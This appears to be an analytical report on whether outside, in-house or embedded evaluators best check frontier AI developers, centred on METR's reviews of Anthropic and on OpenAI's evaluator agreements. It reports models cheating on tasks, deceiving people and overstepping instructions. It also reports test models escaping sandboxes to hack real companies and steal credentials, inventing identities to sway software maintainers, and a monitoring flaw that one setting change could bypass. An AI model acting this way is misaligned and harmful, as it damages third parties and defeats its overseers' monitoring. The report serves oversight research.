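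An outside evaluator also needs enough control to use its own methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing power, funding and access to models had partial independence at most. In one exercise, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record doesn't show that it ran any models.

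Well-funded evaluators of frontier models have a similar problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites reports that developers limit what evaluators can learn about a model and demand results at very short notice. In *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), the US agency NTIA warned that nondisclosure agreements can limit what red-teamers tell the public. An outside evaluator who has two weeks and relies mostly on the developer's own data will struggle to find what the developer overlooked, and one who can't publish their findings adds little credibility.

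### What could make a developer's own word enough

A developer might not need an outsider if something else, such as liability, made its reports credible. Grossman also considers goods whose quality buyers can't verify even after purchase, though they can see when the goods break down. If the seller promises to cover the whole loss from a breakdown, the buyer no longer needs to know how likely one is, and a seller that offers less seems to be hiding something. A developer could make such a promise for an AI agent that handles a shop's refunds, where mistakes are visible and losses are small. The shop would then have little need for an outside test.

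Grossman assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of a breakdown, but a deployer can easily cause one by setting up the agent badly. Dranove and Jin note that warranties are uncommon for professional services, because customers struggle to judge quality even after the work is done. Liability is also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth, so we could infer little about the other nine tenths from its willingness to accept liability.

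Penalties for false statements would make Grossman's assumption that sellers can't lie more realistic. Such penalties could replace an outside evaluator when a claim is precise and someone could later prove it false, such as a claim that the developer ran a named test on the released version and got a certain score. They are little use against vague claims. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and "our model is safe" is not much easier to disprove. Penalties also can't correct an honest mistake. If the law also requires developers to publish every result, they may choose to find out less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings.

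Protecting whistleblowers makes a lie more likely to come out. In the illustrative example, it could reduce the number of unsafe models that readers expect a developer to announce as safe, currently 20, but not the 50 that a weak in-house test misses, because no employee knows about those. Whistleblower protection therefore works best alongside a strong in-house team, and could replace an outsider whose only job is to confirm that the developer reported its results honestly. Even then, the staff's silence should reassure customers only if several people know the results and could speak up without losing their careers.

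Reputation works when customers buy often and soon discover whether they chose well. Akerlof observed that a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less. If a coding model is much worse than advertised, programmers will notice within weeks, so an outside test of its coding mainly saves them time. Reputation is much less informative about rare disasters. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one each year will almost certainly be replaced before it does, so its record will look the same as that of a model with no such risk. Outside evaluators can abuse a good reputation too. Dranove and Jin describe how certifiers may report accurately until people trust them and then exploit that trust.

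Tests that anyone can repeat come closest to letting buyers check a developer's claims for themselves. If a developer publishes the questions, prompts and scoring rules, and the model is on sale, a sceptic can rerun the test. The chance that someone will do so may be enough to keep the developer honest without anyone hiring an outside firm. This works for general abilities such as mathematics and coding, but not for tests that have dangerous contents or lose their value once developers can train on the questions. Outsiders also can't rerun tests on models that are unreleased or that a developer uses only internally.

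A claim that an unreleased model won't help anyone build a biological weapon is hard to verify with any of these substitutes. The developer can't safely publish the full test and couldn't pay for the damage in the worst case, and the model has no track record. Penalties and whistleblowers might expose a lie about the results, but they wouldn't reveal that the test was too weak. Someone outside the company needs to see the test and be able to run a different one.

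## Have outside evaluators found what in-house teams missed?

Outside evaluators have found a few problems that in-house teams missed. The public record is small, and much of it comes from one evaluator, METR, checking one developer, Anthropic. METR has mostly found weak arguments, misreported evidence and mild misbehaviour by models, and has usually agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. In the worst failures that Anthropic reported in 2026, models being tested broke into real companies' computers, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests noticed for months.

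### An unchecked assumption

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by other Anthropic staff and one by METR.

METR received a draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025 and finished its review on 28 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its team saw the unredacted report, the in-house reviewers' draft and samples of test data, and got written and spoken answers from Anthropic staff. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment depended on.

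Some of these assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to catch a model that is planning something harmful. If training rewards or punishes what the model writes there, the model may learn to leave signs of harmful plans out of it. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

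Anthropic's staff discovered the training pressure when they checked something the report relied on, after METR asked about it. Another department of Anthropic could have asked the same question, so this is better evidence for having a persistent second reader than for hiring a separate company. METR's question also didn't end the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by April 2026, the company had found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month to rebuild them. Its account of this episode doesn't mention any outsider.

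METR's review also improved the report in smaller ways. An earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor, a few of them new. METR compared the redacted and unredacted reports and told readers that the redactions were small, clearly marked and justified on balance. Anthropic's staff could have made the same comparison, but readers would have had less reason to believe them.

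METR was less successful at checking whether Anthropic's answers were true. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to the checklist. Anthropic agreed, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account didn't substantially contradict the company's.

### Cheating and a miscounted survey

METR's next review covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It ran from 11 February to 4 March 2026, and METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) notes some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment, its check for unwanted aims and conduct, had missed.

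Some of METR's evidence came from its own tests. While measuring how long a software task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs, probably over twice as often as its predecessor. METR warned that neither comparison was rigorous. Other researchers had seen the model deceive others in a simulated vending-machine business. But METR's list of misbehaviour also includes one example from Anthropic's system card and another that Anthropic described privately, so the in-house team had caught some of it.

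METR inferred that Opus 4.6 might misbehave in other, undetected ways. It still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, partly because the model had been publicly available for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer wouldn't have had that reassurance before the release.

METR also revised its own assessment during the exchange. For example, it had objected that Anthropic hadn't explained why the model now refused to help with safety research less often, but it dropped the objection when Anthropic privately explained the cause. Anthropic also volunteered that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about the model as a result, but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments. After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones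 from its review.

METR then examined another Anthropic report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none believed it could. Five had answered differently before Anthropic followed up with them.

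METR wrote in its March review that all five changed their answers. It later learned from Anthropic that one of them never directly answered the question, so METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had also missed this earlier, when it knew less about the follow-up.

The survey's wording mattered more than the miscount. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was nil. The survey's title and introduction also told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, which may have led them to play down the model's abilities.

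METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It accepted that the risk was very low based on its own test results and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating dangerous research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount. The review ran from 6 March to 27 April, so METR published its criticism of a February report in May.

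### How much access matters

Later in 2026, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight.

METR also had extensive non-public data for the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters more than a miscounted survey answer because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

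Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take them largely on trust. They may well trust METR more than a company that sells the models, but they can't judge whether another expert would have interpreted the evidence differently. METR itself said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

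METR has also tested the software that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents and, according to its *Updates*, found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

### Comparing developers

An in-house team knows its own models best but has little access to its rivals' unreleased ones. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. The report combined benchmark results with eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure.

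METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. To finish hard tasks, or appear to have finished them, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain lasting power.

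METR drew some of this evidence from system cards and from incidents that the companies reported to it privately, so in-house teams had already found many pieces of it. METR combined the evidence from four competitors and added its own tests. It considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than an assessment each time a model goes on sale.

Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models in the early summer of 2025, and published the results that August. Each used the other's programming interface, with some safeguards relaxed so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the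 questions in its tests of whether models make up facts, while OpenAI's own reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

A rival has the skills to do this work and an obvious reason to find fault, so its praise is more convincing than its criticism. Anthropic, for example, reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. But a rival can't easily get access to unreleased models or internal records, for the same reasons that Google pulled back from Scale AI. The published results don't show whether the in-house teams already knew about these weaknesses. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released after the tests, had improved in several of these areas, but it had been developing that model anyway.

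### What outsiders can't see

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and products. When developers shared more, they could substantially influence when the assessment took place, what it covered, and whether it was published.

METR's 2025 checklist illustrates what an evaluator has to take on trust when it can only send requests through a public interface and study the answers. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it hadn't trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on tests of dangerous abilities, that the model had no important tools or methods METR didn't know about, and that the reasoning METR could read was the original rather than a summary. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a competent test can give a falsely reassuring result.

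Short deadlines, such as METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1, make it harder to investigate unexpected results. METR's more useful findings about Opus 4.6 came from weeks of questions and answers, but by then customers were already using the model.

Outsiders also tend to test a model when it is finished or nearly finished, by which time developers may have used earlier versions internally for months. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release. The incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 support this, since one involved an early version of a model and another involved a research prototype that Anthropic never planned to release.

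### The incidents both sides missed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

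Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all three incidents to test environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

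Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it, including one at a security company, whose credentials Mythos 5 then stole and used. The research prototype scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

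Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed, and nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach. The evidence had been in the test records, and Anthropic found it within a day of starting to look. It had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of such records after the tests. Anthropic later wrote that its security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

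Models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* reports that Meta, too, blamed a configuration error by the testing firm. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* explains that the OpenAI incident at Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face one. Irregular said there were no open issues. It was a substantial supplier, having raised $80 million in 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. Serving several developers lets a specialist spread its costs, but it also means that one mistake can affect several of them.

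The UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, deliberately gave models internet access during its own cyber tests and switched off some safeguards. It then reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real open-source software. The institute said that the attempts failed and that it found no resulting harm.

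Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering records to share with METR for an independent investigation. Its first search had overlooked a set of test runs with internet access. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might have found it later, or not at all, if it hadn't been preparing records for METR.

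The January break-in came before both Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and METR's review of it. METR could read the report and ask questions, but Anthropic couldn't tell it about an incident the company hadn't discovered. But METR had identified the general weakness. In its 2025 review, it advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, because otherwise the company's failure to find any meant little. In March 2026, it also recommended monitoring far more of the staff's use of Claude for coding, when Anthropic was monitoring about 10 per cent of it. Neither recommendation singled out test environments.

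Anthropic's own staff made the most progress in explaining the incidents. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew much of this explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the targets were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on.

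An outsider with only a public interface couldn't have studied the original records or the model's internal activity in this way. But the company's first explanation was the more flattering one, and it stood for about six weeks. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with access to the records and to employees, who may share confidential information with METR.

The incidents also exposed gaps in Anthropic's in-house tests. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

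Anthropic has since added such exercises to its tests, along with monitors that can stop a run in progress. When outside testers use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic also asks them to check before each test that their environment is sealed off, tell the model explicitly what it may attack, and watch runs live. These precautions make outside testing safer but more expensive, especially for a small firm.

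### Why the record can't settle the question

Nobody has randomly assigned models to in-house or outside testing and compared what the testers found. The published cases are also a selected group. Developers decide which outsiders to invite, and Anthropic could veto publication of METR's March, May and October 2026 reviews. It vetoed none of them, but nobody can count the reviews that developers prevented or evaluators never proposed. In-house teams also fix many faults without telling anyone, so the public can't compare their successes with the outsiders'.

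The cases also provide little evidence about developers that share less. Anthropic appears in so many of them partly because it let METR publish criticism of it. A more secretive developer's in-house team might be better than Anthropic's or much worse.

An experiment could test whether outside evaluators find faults that in-house teams miss. Anthropic has already planted faults in models to see whether its staff and AI auditors would find them, and they did. METR thought the planted behaviour was too broad and easy to trigger for the test to reveal much about subtle faults. Researchers could plant subtler ones and assign the models at random to in-house and outside teams, giving both the same time and access. Repeating the test with each team's normal access could show how much of any difference comes from access rather than skill.

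Even without an experiment, a developer could learn a lot by having both teams test the same model separately and comparing the faults they find. Suppose the in-house team finds 20 faults, the outside team finds ten, and six are on both lists. The outside team has found four faults that the in-house team missed, and six of the 20 that the in-house team found, or 30 per cent. If it has also found 30 per cent of all the model's faults, there are about 33 in total, of which the two teams together have found 24 and missed about nine. The true total would be higher if both teams tend to miss the same faults, as Anthropic and Irregular did. No developer appears to have published such lists.

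## What changes when outside evaluators work inside the developer?

Outside evaluators have missed problems partly because they couldn't see test records, monitoring software or early versions of models. Embedded evaluation is meant to fix this. An embedded evaluator is employed by another organisation but works inside the developer, usually in its offices and on its computers, with access close to an employee's. The arrangement falls between testing in-house and buying tests from an outside firm. Embedded evaluators know the developer's systems and can follow up a surprising result the same day. They also report to the public, and the developer doesn't control their careers.

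METR was the first outside evaluator to work inside a developer, in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The software monitored only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and changing a single setting removed the label. An agent that changed the setting would have been much less likely to be scrutinised. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, but Anthropic's staff, who had that knowledge, apparently hadn't noticed it.

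A second trial showed that working on site isn't enough. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

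In the September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. He argued that these evaluators are key to checking whether developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced specific arrangements, which differ a good deal.

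### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture first. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, which is at least $400 million a year combined if spread evenly. DSIT's 2024 estimate put the value added by the UK's specialised AI assurance firms at £0.36 billion in total. Spending and value added are different measures, but the agreement may be roughly as large as that whole group of firms.

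Accenture also has a commercial interest in Claude. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with the firm and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code by September 2026. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's consulting business. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. When it announced the agreement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. Pooled funding would address the problem of Anthropic paying its own evaluator, but Accenture would still make money from helping its clients use Claude.

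There are reasons to choose Accenture anyway. It can probably hire and train evaluators much faster than a nonprofit can, and it has seen how large organisations use AI in practice.

METR's arrangement is closer to what Amodei promised. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's earlier reviews. The six use company hardware and have almost the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

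Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have no equity in the developer and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's money, so it may well meet that standard. But an evaluator can have a stake in the result without depending on the developer.

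Even without a veto, Anthropic can still redact evidence. It redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the right to disclose that material was redacted and to say whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Deep access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that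 "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside evaluators. OpenAI presents its agreements with them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. All four agreements concern alignment and safeguards while OpenAI is training its models or using them internally.

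METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks). It can set its own priorities within that run and test checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check whether OpenAI's in-house alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to get a good score).

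Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent check, though it may be very useful to OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Scope | Length | Access | Main audience | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Investment planned over five years | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic and the public | No agreed standard for reporting yet |
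| METR at Anthropic | Risks from models and safety practices | Ongoing | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | The public | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert OpenAI's controls | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | The public | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material |
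| Goodfire at OpenAI | Inner workings of models in training | Unclear | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform | OpenAI's researchers | Some findings as the work progresses |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run, then monitoring | Two assessments planned | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI's general rules on publication and disclosure periods |
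| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | The public and a board committee | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing published on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. At least one of the models Transluce will test is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish any results about it. This is a serious restriction, because the public can't test that model either. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted report.

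The critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are checking.

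That may be a fair defence of a pilot, since an evaluator checking one training run doesn't need to see everything. But an assessor who can see only what is relevant has to rely on the developer to decide what that is, and the incidents of 2026 turned up in records that nobody had thought to check.

### What Apollo agreed to

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They want to know whether models try to undermine their own alignment and controls, or those of the models that will succeed them. Apollo will examine four claims:

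- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Strong tests don't get them to do so.
- They haven't tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

This structure follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because OpenAI's finding no attempts means much less if it can't detect this kind of reasoning.

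Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Suppose Apollo found that a training task had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the description of the task, which might be a trade secret, but not to drop the finding just because it was embarrassing. Apollo could then tell readers that its main evidence had been removed.

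This is a real protection, but an unfavorable finding about training will nearly always depend on confidential details, so OpenAI will usually have a legitimate reason to redact something. Readers won't be able to tell whether it also had a less legitimate one.

The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule stops an offhand or mistaken remark from becoming a published finding. It also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish what employees say about the company, especially on matters that leave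 no written record, such as pressure to meet a deadline.

Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reported that if anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

Transluce isn't taking any payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Under the same norms, it refuses payment that depends on the outcome and doesn't accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

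### Checking the agreements against five conditions

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September, the same day as the Accenture announcement. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also include Transluce's chief executive and others who work for evaluators and would benefit from wider access. The letter sets five conditions for credible embedded evaluation.

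The first is independence. Evaluators should keep editorial control and disclose conflicts. Frontier developers shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. Accenture clearly fails because it does other significant business with frontier developers. Goodfire's independence is doubtful because Anthropic has a stake in it and it discussed a sale or partnership with OpenAI. Transluce does well, and so does Apollo if it keeps to its policy. METR took no payment for its work on Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

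The letter also asks developers to use several evaluators with different expertise, covering a range of risks, and to let them publish their disagreements. Anthropic has three, including a specialist in biology. OpenAI has four, but has given them closely related subjects, so its first phase leaves out dangers such as biological weapons. But if METR and Apollo both look for misbehaviour in training and reach different conclusions, the overlap will help readers judge how reliable such assessments are.

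Transparency is the third condition. The signatories want evaluators to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to have direct contact with the developer's board. They would limit redactions to a set period and a short list of reasons, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Apollo and Transluce meet much of this, and Transluce can raise concerns with OpenAI's board committee directly. But the letter's approach wouldn't allow the blanket ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment are harder to judge, because information that could speed up other developers might count as intellectual property, a public safety matter, or both.

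Fourth, evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture don't guarantee that funding, because Anthropic can stop them. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI could still narrow or cancel the fuller assessment that the two intend to begin in early 2027.

The last condition is that outside evaluators have the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest. Anthropic has described similar access for Accenture, but the details are still unsettled. None of OpenAI's four agreements meets the condition, given the limits on scope and on access to staff and internal messages.

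SecureBio is hard to classify. The letter lists it, along with METR and Transluce, as an early adopter of AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the terms of an evaluation. This is some reason to expect its work at Anthropic to follow similar rules.

### What better access is worth

The best argument for embedding is that outsiders can't answer some questions. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success, which made the measurement almost useless.

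METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious and that OpenAI's monitoring had also caught some of it. It would worry more about a later model that seemed to behave better, since training might have taught it to hide its misbehaviour. METR thought pre-release tests couldn't determine whether this had happened without deep access to internal systems. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as robust oversight.

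An embedded evaluator can compare checkpoints. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite. Someone who tests only the finished model sees the last figure but not what caused the rise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of final models couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

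Embedding also reduces some of the difficulties that push developers towards testing in-house. Once the evaluators have a signed contract and laptops, they can begin a new test without negotiating again. The developer can also share more with them because secret material stays on its own machines.

But embedding weakens the main economic advantage of an outside specialist, which is that several developers can share its costs. Six people working at OpenAI can't test Anthropic's models that week, and a developer may insist on a gap before they work for a rival. METR can reuse its methods at both companies, but it needs separate staff for each. An embedded team may therefore cost about as much as an in-house team of the same size, so developers will have to want it for its credibility or for a skill they can't hire.

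### Access on the developer's terms

An embedded evaluation team needs the developer's permission for access that an in-house team has by default. OpenAI decides on each of Transluce's requests, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's first report can decline to host the evaluator again. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. They want developers to explain why they refuse a request, and they want evaluators to work continuously and report at least quarterly. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce are much shorter than the continuous arrangement they propose.

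Voluntary access also puts the more open developers at a disadvantage, because they take on risks that a developer avoids by letting no outside evaluators in. An embedded evaluator may find something embarrassing or create a record that a court can demand. For example, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions whether evaluators can "verify" much yet, however good their access. The field has no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced AI might try to escape human control, so an embedded evaluator often has to make a judgement call. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards from judgements whose evidence is secret. This is a good argument for publishing more, but some of the evidence would help competitors or criminals, and checking that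 part privately is better than not checking it at all.

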